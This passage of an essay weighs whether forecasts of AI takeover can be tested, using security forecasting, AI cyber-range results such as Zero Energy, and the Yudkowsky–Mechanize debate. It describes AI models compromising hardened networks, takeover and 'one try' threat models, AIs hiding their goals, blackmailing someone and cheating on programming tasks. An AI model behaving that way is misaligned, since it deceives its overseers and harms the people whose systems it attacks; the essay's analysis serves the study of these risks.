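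Another commenter answered with a notice from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Its developers had fixed some crashes that showed signs of corrupted memory, without waiting for a demonstrated exploit, and presumed that with enough effort someone could have exploited at least some of them. Someone replied that Mozilla could presume this because people had already built tens of thousands of exploits from similar flaws, while alignment researchers did not agree on what the real problems were. Both points seem right. Mozilla was in effect predicting from a partial attack and a long record of what such crashes lead to.

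The slogan, taken literally, would also have been bad advice about quantum computers. Cryptographers held their first conference on post-quantum encryption in 2006, when the best demonstration of quantum factoring was a machine that had factored 15 into 3 and 5. But they already knew the whole attack and were waiting only for the hardware, so their foresight doesn't support predictions by people who cannot describe an attack.

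Nobody can safely meet the demand for a full demonstration with a superintelligence, because the demonstration would itself cause the disaster. One reader who later reviewed lc's post suggested a gentler rule, that people should either show a proof of concept or admit they are unsure. Others in the 2023 thread pointed out that researchers were already building small models of the feared behaviour. Critics replied that these models behaved much the same in training and in tests, whereas the feared AI would behave well in training and very differently afterwards.

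The best reply to lc's slogan in that thread distinguishes two situations. If Alice says that Bob's program contains a specific flaw, Bob can fairly ask her to demonstrate it. But if Bob says he is 99.99999% sure that his program has no critical flaw, Alice can fairly doubt him without naming one. She may mention a possible flaw as an illustration, but Bob does not win the argument by showing that his program lacks it.

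This is a good answer to Bob, but it doesn't establish that anyone will break his program. Bob has put the chance of a critical flaw at one in ten million. If Alice puts it at 1%, she thinks he is wrong by a factor of 100,000, but she still expects the program to be sound. In December 2017, a critic could reasonably have said that nobody should be sure of any one of the 69 designs in the competition for post-quantum encryption, but a prediction that all of them would be broken would have been wrong about 36, by Bernstein's count nearly six years later.

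Alice needs a base rate to turn her doubt into a prediction. For large programs written in C, the base rate is high enough that she can usually predict with confidence that somebody will find a serious flaw within a few years. Nobody has a comparable record for contests between people and a superintelligence. The distinction therefore rules out near-certainty that AI will be safe, but it does not show that a superintelligence would win.

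It also counts against near-certainty of disaster. One commenter in the thread argued that, with so much unknown, a reasonable person might put the risk of extinction anywhere from 10% to 90%, but not outside that range. The exact limits are arbitrary, but Coral's million to one would be hard to defend under any similar rule.

Doubt alone can justify precautions. In April 2026 the people who run LessWrong published a warning, *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked*. The warning is too open-ended to refute, but users can sensibly respond by keeping secrets out of private messages on the site. Schneier took a similar position on AI in 2023. He signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, then explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI threatened human extinction. He considered the risk worth taking seriously,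 but "not something to panic over".

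## Repeated breaches and a single takeover: which predictions can be tested

Alice could get a base rate for Bob's program because people have attacked many other programs. Attackers break into computer systems thousands of times a year, so anyone who forecasts breaches soon learns how accurate their forecasts are. An AI takeover of the world would happen at most once. How much this difference matters depends on what repetition adds to a forecast.

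### What twenty targets can show

Suppose a red team is about to attack twenty computer systems. One forecaster gives each system a 95% chance of being breached, and another gives each a 50% chance. After the attacks, the likelihood ratio measures how strongly the results favour one forecaster over the other. It is the probability of the actual results under one forecast divided by their probability under the other.

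| Result | Probability according to the 95% forecaster | Probability according to the 50% forecaster | Forecaster favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only target falls | 95% | 50% | 95%, by 1.9 to 1 |
| The only target holds | 5% | 50% | 50%, by 10 to 1 |
| 19 of 20 targets fall | 38% | 0.0019% | 95%, by nearly 20,000 to 1 |
| 10 of 20 targets fall | 0.0000011% | 18% | 50%, by 16 million to 1 |

Each system that is broken multiplies the odds in favour of the first forecaster by 0.95 ÷ 0.5, or 1.9. The one that holds divides them by 10. Together, the twenty results multiply the odds by 1.9^19 ÷ 10, or about 19,800.

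A reader who thinks one of the two forecasters is right might start with odds of 99 to 1 against the 95% forecaster. Those odds should still be 52 to 1 against after a single breach, but about 200 to 1 in favour after 19 breaches in 20 attacks.

The twenty results favour 95% over 99% by only 2.3 to 1, so telling those two apart would require a much longer record. The calculation also assumes that the results are independent, which they would not be if one flaw let attackers into all twenty systems.

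People can also pool forecasts that give different probabilities. EPSS, a public scoring system, estimates how likely attackers are to exploit each of more than 250,000 known vulnerabilities. To test its accuracy, people can take all the vulnerabilities that EPSS put at around 10% and see whether attackers exploited about a tenth of them. Empirical Security's *Probability and Prediction* points out that a single vulnerability cannot show whether EPSS is accurate, because unlikely things sometimes happen.

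### Predicting breaches from the outside

In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Liu, Sarabi and colleagues tried to predict which organisations would suffer a security incident, using only what anyone can observe from outside. They collected 258 measurements of each organisation's network. Five were signs of poor management, such as the share of its website certificates that browsers do not trust. Nearly all the others described how many of its machines appeared on public blacklists for spam, phishing or scanning other networks, and how long these bad spells lasted.

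None of these measurements has to correspond to a vulnerability, so the predictions based on them were outcome-level. A faulty certificate, for example, may not let anybody in, but it suggests that nobody is looking after the network.

Liu and colleagues trained a program on roughly the earlier half of the incidents reported between August 2013 and December 2014, then tested it on the later half. At one setting, it flagged 90% of the organisations that went on to have an incident and 10% of the others. On the largest collection of incidents, it predicted up to twelve months ahead about as well as one month ahead.

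The figures on the pattern of an organisation's bad spells over time were the best predictors when each type of figure was used alone. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because people's habits change more slowly than attackers' methods. That fits elspood's experience that the leaders' attitude was the best guide to an organisation's flaws.

Overall accuracy would be a poor way to score these forecasts. Far fewer than 1% of organisations had a reported incident, so someone who always answered "safe" would be right more than 99% of the time without ever predicting a breach. Because incidents are so rare, most warnings would also be false alarms. If 1,000 of the 2.9 million networks in the study had an incident, the program would flag 900 of them along with about 290,000 others. A flag multiplies the odds of an incident by nine, but those odds start so low that only about one flagged network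 in 320 would have an incident.

The result should be discounted a little because Liu and colleagues made these predictions in hindsight, and the 90% and 10% figures come from the best of several settings they tried on the test data. They also note that the program would have flagged four of the five biggest breaches of 2014, but that count depends on the threshold, which was 0.85. Home Depot scored 0.85 and Target scored 0.84.

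### Predicting the number of vulnerabilities

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, publishes forecasts of how many vulnerabilities will be added to the CVE list, a public catalogue that gives each one a number. FIRST (2025) expected 45,505 new entries in 2025, an increase of 11%, and gave a range of 41,000 to 50,000.

Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026) gives the count as 49,972 and calls the forecast "bang on". That is generous, since the count was almost 10% above FIRST's central figure and crossed the upper limit of its confidence range on the last day of the year. Still, the forecast was closer than assuming the 2024 total would repeat, which would have given about 41,000 and an error twice as large.

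FIRST then changed its method to allow for higher CVE counts. Its forecast for 2026 had a median of 59,427 and a 90% range of 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026).

| Year | Central forecast | Range | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45,505 | 41,000 to 50,000 | 49,972 |
| 2026 | 59,427 | 30,012 to 117,673 | About 100,000 by 13 November |

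Early scores of the second forecast depend on which figure is used as the forecast. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) found that the count for January to April was 46% above FIRST's forecast, but it used an annual forecast of 43,757, far below the median that FIRST had published. With the published median and the same monthly pattern, the excess was only about 8%.

The reason for the growth was also unclear. Gamblin attributed it to two organisations that had expanded their cataloguing. One of them, GitHub, recorded 785 entries in the first four months of 2025 and 4,313 in the same months of 2026, partly because it added old flaws that had never had a CVE number. The count therefore depends on how much cataloguing people do as well as how many flaws they find.

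In June, FIRST raised its forecast to about 66,000, an increase that Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) attributes mostly to AI tools that search for flaws. The new forecast was still much too low. Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 entries on 13 November, while another tally had 97,664 the next morning. By 4 December the total was 114% above the figure for all of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). At the average pace since May, the year will end close to the top of FIRST's range, and whether the total falls within that range may depend on whose count one uses.

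If the range holds, it will be largely because it was so wide, with a top almost four times its bottom. Widening a range makes it harder to refute but less useful. A correct 90% range should fail about once in ten years, so two years of results are too few to show much about whether FIRST's ranges are the right width. But FIRST could learn from its 2025 forecast and make another in 2026.

Even a perfect count of vulnerabilities would not show how many systems were compromised. Cornelißen cites VulnCheck's finding that the share of these vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

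### An event with one result

Forecasts of an AI takeover can't be pooled in this way, but a single result would still provide some information. Suppose one person gives a 95% chance that AI will have taken control from humans by 2050, and another gives 5%. If humans are still in control in 2050, that result favours the second forecast by 19 to 1. The result would matter much less for less confident forecasts, favouring 5% over 20% by only about 1.2 to 1. If the forecasts had no deadline, Herley's argument implies that the result would favour neither.

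Yudkowsky and Soares predict what will happen if anyone builds a superintelligence, so their prediction cannot be tested until somebody does. A forecast for 2050 combines that prediction with a guess about how fast AI will progress. If nobody has built a superintelligence by 2050, the guess about timing was wrong, but the prediction about takeover remains untested.

A takeover would favour the 95% forecaster by the same 19 to 1, but if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to record the result. If some people survived, they would have little use for the lesson. People can both record the result and learn from it only if no takeover happens, which counts against the pessimist. A future list of scored takeover forecasts would therefore make pessimists look less accurate than they are, much as published penetration tests may make red teams look better than they are.

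### The charge in the Mechanize essay

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accept that nobody can be expected to produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence. But they argue that a theory about how training shapes AI ought to make predictions about existing AIs, and they call a theory that makes none "functionally unfalsifiable".

Most of their essay concerns what an AI would want. They doubt that AIs trained by current methods will end up with alien goals, and they point out that millions of people use AIs every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. They seem much less doubtful that a large enough advantage in ability would decide a conflict. In one of their examples, genetically enhanced humans eventually become able to defeat everyone else easily. The security precedent concerns who would win, so it does not help answer the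 main part of their criticism.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because its developers repeatedly trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. They say such a plot is implausible without specific evidence, and that the same reasoning could explain away any kind act.

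The comparison leaves out that people trust the coworker because they have met many people who share food, and hardly any of them were poisoners. This base rate makes the plot implausible. The cookies add almost nothing, since a poisoner would bring them too. Nobody has a base rate for the goals of very capable AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that friendly talk is weak evidence, but that doesn't show that an AI's goals are hostile.

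Barnett and colleagues also object to how Yudkowsky and Soares have dealt with surprises. They say the two failed to foresee language models, or how easy it would be to make such capable AIs friendly, and then maintained that their views had been compatible with these developments all along. A theory gets little credit for being merely compatible with an observation, just as the 50% forecaster gets little credit for a view that was compatible with 19 breaches out of 20.

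### Learning by trial and error, and the "one try"

Engineers usually make a technology safe by building it, seeing what goes wrong and improving the next version. Cars and planes became much safer this way. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that this approach will not work for superintelligence, because an AI is at first too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, but past a certain point it would succeed if it tried. They call this transition "the gap". Engineers can test their methods only before it, but the methods "need to work after the gap, on the first try."

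Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp division. They describe a long range of ability between a powerless agent and one that could easily take over the world. Microsoft is somewhere in the middle, because nobody could simply switch it off but it could not wipe out humanity. They argue that AIs will also pass through this middle range, where people will be able to see and correct problems. They add that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI kept releasing models and fixing their faults, without any single solution to the alignment problem.

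Gradual progress still leaves only "one try". Even if AIs improve a little at a time, there will be a first AI that could win, and people will have tested their methods only on AIs that could not. Gradual progress makes that first AI more similar to the ones already tested, so the methods should be more likely to work on it. How much this helps depends on whether the remaining differences are important.

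A small change can sometimes make a large difference, as when two extra steps put SHA-256 out of attackers' reach. For AI, the important change might be in its incentives, because an AI that expects to lose a fight has a reason to behave well and loses that reason once it expects to win. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with imaginary dragons that people try to enslave. However slowly the dragons grow, they can wait until they are big enough to kill everyone, and then do so. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons do not exist, so nobody can learn about AI from them.

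They are right that the dragons are not evidence. But the story does show that the two sides disagree about whether good behaviour in an AI that cannot take over predicts good behaviour in one that can. The improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5 doesn't settle this, because none of those models could have taken over.

### No agreed set of similar cases

In 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related objection to numerical estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. To calculate a probability from past experience, a forecaster needs a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one. An insurer, for example, can use the accident records of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that extinction caused by AI has no reference class because nothing like it has ever happened.

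A forecast of whether human defences will fail depends almost entirely on which security record the forecaster compares them to. A forecaster who compares them to published defences for machine learning models would expect them to fail about 95% of the time. The figure would be 48% for one who compares them to the designs in the post-quantum competition, while one who compares them to AES would think they might hold for decades.

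Forecasters of ordinary breaches face the same choice, but they can check it against results. Liu and colleagues did not know which features of a network mattered, so they tried many and kept the combination that predicted later incidents. In the post-quantum competition, the results showed that forecasters needed a separate failure rate for the lattice designs. Forecasters of a single event cannot use its result to improve their choice.

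The lack of a reference class is a good reason to distrust any precise estimate of the risk, whether 95% or 0.1%, but it isn't a reason to think the risk is low.

### Evidence from weaker AIs

One reply is that the theory behind the takeover prediction also applies to current AIs. According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of behaviour that fit their view that AIs pursue alien goals. The list includes a model blackmailing someone, one regularly cheating on programming tasks, and chatbots driving users into delusion.

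Barnett and colleagues answer that all six are human behaviours. People blackmail, cheat and flatter, so the list fits a theory of "human drives" better. But it is hard to think of any bad behaviour that no human has shown, so this theory is almost as flexible as the one it is meant to replace. Human drives also would not make a very powerful AI safe. When another user reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objected that a human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, simply because that person's preferences would differ from other people's.

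A bigger problem with the six examples is that Yudkowsky and Soares present them after the event, as Karger and Schell did with their hypothesis about Multics, so nobody can tell how many other behaviours would have fitted equally well. For a real test, supporters would have to specify in advance which behaviours they expect, in which models and how often.

Supporters of the hidden-goals theory would also have to count the absence of the predicted behaviours as evidence against it, rather than as a sign that the model is hiding its goals well. Suppose the theory gives a 60% chance that the next model will blackmail someone in a certain test, and a rival theory gives 20%. If the model does so, the odds of the theory over its rival triple. If it doesn't, they halve, since 0.4 ÷ 0.8 is 0.5.

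Another commenter on the forum thought there were good reasons to expect the dangerous behaviour only in very capable systems. That may be true, but it weakens the reply, because the later the signs are supposed to appear, the fewer of the theory's predictions people can check in time.

### Whether optimism is easier to test

Supporters can also answer that the optimistic forecast is no easier to test, which is nearly right. Without a deadline, nothing could refute the prediction that AI will take over, and nothing could confirm the prediction that it never will. A takeover would refute the second prediction, which makes it better by Popper's standard, but that is little comfort because only the disaster could refute it.

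This difference also disappears once both sides give a date and a probability. Someone who gives a 5% chance of takeover by 2050 also gives a 95% chance of no takeover by then, so any result that scores one statement scores the other. Critics therefore need an argument other than untestability for putting the chance of takeover at 5% rather than 95%.

Barnett and colleagues argue that trial and error has worked so far and should continue to work. This argument also uses AIs that could not take over to draw a conclusion about AIs that could. Several generations of language models support it, which is more of a record than the pessimists have, but that record covers only the easier case, AIs that could not take over.

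The security record offers no general rule for such cases, since some people wrongly expected RSA-129 to last and others wrongly expected SHA-2 to be broken soon.

### Forecasting a single event from general laws

A better reply is that people often forecast single events successfully, without a base rate for the event itself, by applying laws they have tested on other events. Diffie and Hellman designed a machine to search through every DES key before anyone had done so, and they could be confident that the search would work because every step was ordinary computing.

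Similarly, two chess players can play their first game against each other only once, but the Elo formula gives the odds, and millions of games between other players have tested it.

To forecast a takeover like this, people would need a similar rule for conflicts outside games, one that gives the chance of winning from the difference in ability and the resources on each side, and nobody has one. The difference in ability alone would not be enough, since even Stockfish has lost games when playing without its queen.

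The commenter who expected the danger signs to come late also defended reasoning without data, writing that logical and structural arguments remain valid ways to learn about the future. This is true, but a valid argument is only as reliable as its premises. If a conclusion depends on five independent premises, each 90% likely to be true, the probability that all five are true is only 59%. Such an argument is useful because people can test its premises one at a time, including some on weaker AIs.

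### What would count against the prediction

The table lists four claims that make a takeover more likely, with a way to test each of them before anyone builds a superintelligence.

| Claim | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The more capable side wins | Each new generation of AI attacks the same set of well-built, actively defended networks with the same resources | The share of networks that fall stops rising while the AIs keep improving |
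| An attacker can keep what it takes | Defenders are free to disconnect machines, restore backups and call for help | Defenders win back control as often against the strongest AIs as against weaker ones |
| Safety methods fail when AIs become much more capable | Developers freeze their methods, then apply them unchanged to a much more capable model | The methods keep working |
| Training produces goals that nobody intended | Both sides write down in advance which unintended behaviours they expect and how often | The behaviours are as rare as the critics predicted |

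The third test is the closest to the "one try" claim because it replaces a single first try, which can't be tested, with a series of smaller ones. Suppose supporters of the claim expect frozen methods to fail at half of these jumps in ability, while critics expect them to fail at a tenth. If the methods work at six jumps in a row, the result favours the critics by 0.9^6 ÷ 0.5^6, or 34 to 1. Three failures in six would favour the supporters by 21 to 1.

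An AI that hid its goals could make a failed method look successful. Researchers can partly check for this by secretly training unwanted goals into some models and asking a separate team to find them. If the team finds only one in ten, its failure to find anything in an ordinary model is very weak evidence that the model has no unwanted goals. Finding nine in ten would make that evidence much stronger, but some doubt would remain because planted goals may be easier to find than goals that arise on their own.

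None of these tests involves an AI that could win, so a supporter can always say that the models were not yet capable enough. To prevent this, supporters would have to state beforehand how capable a model must be for its results to count. Critics should likewise say in advance which demonstrations of dangerous behaviour they would accept. The same forum commenter complained that people dismiss such demonstrations because the researchers provoked the behaviour or because the setting was artificial.

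Betting is one way to make both sides commit to predictions. In the comments on the reposted essay, one person offered to bet up to $10,000 against AI arriving soon or against the supposed implications of its early arrival. Nobody could collect on winning a bet that everyone will die, so the two sides would have to agree on earlier events whose outcomes they predict differently.

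## AI systems as attackers, 2025 and 2026

The security reply assumes that a more capable attacker finds ways in that defenders did not foresee. In 2025 and 2026, people could check this assumption within months, because AI companies kept releasing better models and testers kept trying them against the same targets. Many of the most useful results come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests new models, often before release.

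In 2025, AI models were still uneven at hacking. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* puts their success rate on apprentice-level tasks at about 50% that year, up from under 9% in 2023. A model also completed an expert-level task, one that may require ten years of experience, for the first time in 2025. But the people who set these tasks usually know the solutions already, so the scores measure the models' skill and not whether they can surprise a defender.

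### The Last Ones, a network with a planted route

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network that takes 32 steps to attack completely. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI found that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and that human experts would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. With ten attempts each, the difference between the two versions could easily be due to chance.

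The Last Ones is a poor test of the assumption because AISI arranged the range's flaws in a chain for the attacker to follow, and so had foreseen every step. In an earlier evaluation, AISI also acknowledged that its ranges had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

### Zero Energy, a network without one

AISI's next range, Zero Energy, had no deliberately planted attack route, and its builders knew of no way to break in. Anyone who expected a model to break in was therefore predicting success without a known attack.

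The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The range took five months to design, build and secure. Its network had separate sections for office work, management and research, and its protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated computer for administrators. The models had to gain administrative control of the research section without hints.

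AISI announced the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). All three models tested came from OpenAI.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

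Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. It is close to the flaw hypothesis method that Weissman and Linde taught to human teams in the 1970s.

### The conditions of the test

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the test's limits. Several of them made the attack easier:

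- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks.
- The network ran automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- One set of Windows protections was off because it did not work well inside the simulation.
- The machines' security updates dated from before September 2026.
- An error in setting up the network gave the models access to internal systems that they should have had to reach for themselves.

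Other conditions made the test harder. The network had no staff to deceive and none of the forgotten old equipment that accumulates in real companies. AISI also thought that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide might have improved the models' results. It called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a fair description of what the models can do, but a real company would not necessarily be in at least as much danger, since it may have people who notice an intruder and disconnect the machines. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, similarly warned that the test does not show that a model could evade a capable security team, though he added that many real networks may be less secure than Zero Energy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security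 Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

The most important limit on these results is the models' extra access. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI describes the models as having started "from a position of assumed compromise", although they had no login details. European regulators would call this a leg-up and record it separately. The results show what the two models can do once they can reach a company's internal systems, but not how often they could gain that access. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

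The error is also a small piece of evidence for the assumption. Three expert organisations worked on the network or its design, yet it went into the test with a mistake that gave outsiders a better starting position. In 1972, Anderson expected large systems to have this kind of failure.

GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes do not show that it would always succeed, even on this network. A model with a true success rate of 80% would still have a 7% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. More importantly, all 23 successful runs were against the same network, so a forecaster has only one example from which to estimate a base rate for hardened networks. In that example, the attackers had more access than the network's builders intended.

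### Flaws in real software

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run on Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes. The difference between the models looks enormous partly because each run counts only as a success or a failure, so a small improvement can take a model past the last obstacle in every run.

A test with many targets gives a more gradual picture. The security company Irregular set both models to work on real software and hardware, where they had to find flaws that nobody had published. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

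| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The newer model did better at every level except the highest, where both failed completely. This supports a weaker form of the assumption, that a more capable attacker finds more unforeseen flaws but still finds none in some targets. The difficulty labels are only a rough guide, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.

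Attacks on real organisations have so far provided less support. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI appeared to have enabled an attack that disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions in November. But according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the NCSC found that the attacks it described exploited no new weaknesses, and that AI had not given the attackers abilities beyond those of ordinary criminals. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. These attackers did not need to find anything unforeseen, because many organisations had left known weaknesses unfixed.

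### Scoring the forecasts

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The forecast specified a target, a class of attackers, a deadline and a measure of success, and it was wrong. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

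To its credit, AISI did not make the excuse that its forecast applied to the network as designed, and that the network in the test had an extra opening. By that argument, the forecast has not yet been properly tested, and a model released in the last weeks of December could still prove it wrong.

The failed forecast supports the security reply's claim that a capable attacker can surprise well-informed defenders, since the people who built the network did not expect it to fall. But it counts against the claim that experts can foresee who will win. AISI knew the target in complete detail, had tested every leading model for years and was forecasting only a few months ahead, yet it predicted the wrong winner.

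AISI's forecasts of the general trend were also too cautious. It measures progress by a time horizon, the length of the security tasks that a model can complete reliably, where length means the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The choice makes a large difference:

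- doubling every 8 months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/8), or 2.8, in a year
- doubling every 4.7 months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/4.7), or 5.9.

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026, and progress kept exceeding them, according to *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* on the Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro.

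OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra before releasing it and wrote that it could not rule out that the model's hacking ability was "Critical" under its safety rules. A model meets that threshold if, without human help, it can either find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI later rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical, and AISI considers its own results consistent with that rating for both models. OpenAI's uncertainty about GPT-6 Astra was a sensible reason to strengthen safeguards, but its statement deserves little credit as a forecast, because it would have been just as compatible with a model that fell short of the threshold.

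Forecasts have also overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, made numerical predictions about AI progress in general. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026 their preliminary figure was 75%.

| Forecast | Date | Result by 5 December 2026 |
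|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*'s measures of general AI progress | April 2025 | Too fast |
| Time horizon for security tasks doubles every 8 months | November 2025 | Too slow |
| It doubles every 4.7 months | February 2026 | Too slow |
| No model released in 2026 solves Zero Energy | 2026 | Wrong, with extra access for the models |
| AI-powered malware features in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028 | November 2026 | Open |

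In the last forecast, the NCSC called such an attack "highly likely", a phrase British government analysts normally use for a probability of about 80 to 90%. To make the forecast easy to score, the NCSC would still need to specify how much of the malware's work AI has to do and whether "by 2028" includes 2028 itself.

### AI as a cryptanalyst

A cipher is in some ways a cleaner target than a network, because nobody can misconfigure its mathematics before the test and other people can check a published attack.

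In July 2026 Anthropic published Claude's cryptanalysis of HAWK, a lattice-based signature design entered in a later NIST competition, and of AES with some of its rounds removed. Neither HAWK nor this shortened AES protects everyday traffic. People had broken nearly half of the designs in the earlier post-quantum competition without AI, so finding a weakness in a young design is not by itself a sign of superhuman skill. Attacks on shortened AES show progress against a much older target, but as with SHA-256, they may stop well short of the full version.

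Anthropic followed these results in November with papers on lattice cryptography. Lattices matter more in practice because ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main replacements for today's public-key systems, are both based on them. Even after these papers, Anthropic is moving its own systems to the two standards sooner than it had planned.

The disclosures of early December concerned cryptography already in use. The American government mentioned the discoveries in an announcement on 2 December. OpenAI and Anthropic later said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and "have always existed". The companies had reported them to the government and consulted it on what to disclose. They do not consider the findings an immediate threat to the public. They also say the findings do not affect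 NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers.

If the weaknesses are serious, they are the best evidence so far for the assumption about capable attackers, because human cryptographers have had decades to study the algorithms that protect the internet and strong incentives to publish any flaw. Zero Energy, by contrast, existed for only a few months, and only its builders and reviewers had looked for ways into it.

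The public cannot yet judge how serious they are. The companies have not disclosed:

- which algorithms are affected
- how much easier the weaknesses make an attack, or whether anyone could afford to carry it out
- whether the two companies found the same weakness
- how much of the work the models did and how much the researchers did
- when they made the discoveries
- which other algorithms their models attacked without success.

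A "weakness" can be anything from the best attack on full AES, which makes no practical difference, to the attack that completely broke SIKE. The companies' behaviour suggests something more serious than the AES result. They had planned to finish replacing their own cryptography several years from now, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. The National Security Agency described the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, as a "significant threat" to systems that protect important information, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. But the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break 2,048-bit RSA, a widely used standard.

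It also matters that the models' failed attacks are not listed. Finding weaknesses in two algorithms would mean that cryptography in general is in trouble if the models attacked only three, but would be much less alarming if they attacked two hundred. Readers of published penetration tests also often can't tell how many attacks failed.

### Did the quantum planners predict this?

Governments had been planning for years to replace RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography because a large quantum computer would break both. The NCSC's 2025 timetable gave British organisations until 2035 to finish. The weaknesses announced in December were found using ordinary mathematics and AI, without a quantum computer. The companies' remedy is the same replacement, so the planners appear to have been right that some of today's cryptography would need replacing, though they expected a different attack.

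The quantum planners based their forecast on a particular attack that mathematicians had described in 1994, and they were waiting for a machine that could run it. One could call their forecast a correct outcome-level prediction, but it differs from that of the passenger on Yudkowsky's ride to the airport, whose reason for expecting to arrive holds whichever road the driver takes. If somebody predicts that a bridge will collapse in an earthquake and a ship knocks it down first, the collapse is not evidence of how well the forecaster understands earthquakes.

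Some planners did think more broadly. The Record, a security news site, reported that the NCSC had confirmed the discovery was new and valid, and had said it was "in the set of scenarios that we were contemplating". The claim is modest and probably true, because cryptographers have always known that someone might find a better attack. Bernstein had been urging people to guard against unknown attacks for the same reason.

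A set of scenarios is not a forecast unless it includes how likely the planners thought each one was. As lc pointed out about researchers who list every possible disaster, a longer list is more likely to include whatever happens. Suppose the NCSC had given a 10% chance that AI would reveal a serious weakness in widely used cryptography by the end of 2026, while others gave 1%. The result would then favour the NCSC by 10 to 1, provided the weakness proved serious. But the NCSC's remark includes no probability or date, so nobody can score it.

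The planners deserve more credit for their precaution. Before anyone announced the new weaknesses, they had standards ready that were based on different mathematics, and people can use these however the old ones fail. If the planners had only made quantum computers harder to buy, their forecast would have been just as good, but their preparations would have been useless against this threat.

Hybrid encryption therefore looks a little weaker. Until the companies name the affected algorithms, the public cannot tell how much protection the elliptic-curve layer still gives.

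### Who gains in the end

Attackers and defenders can both use AI to find flaws. Schneier expects defenders to gain most in the end, because a software maker can use AI to find and fix flaws in its own code before release. An attacker with an equally good AI would find few left to exploit. He expects a dangerous transition first, while people still run old software that nobody has searched this way.

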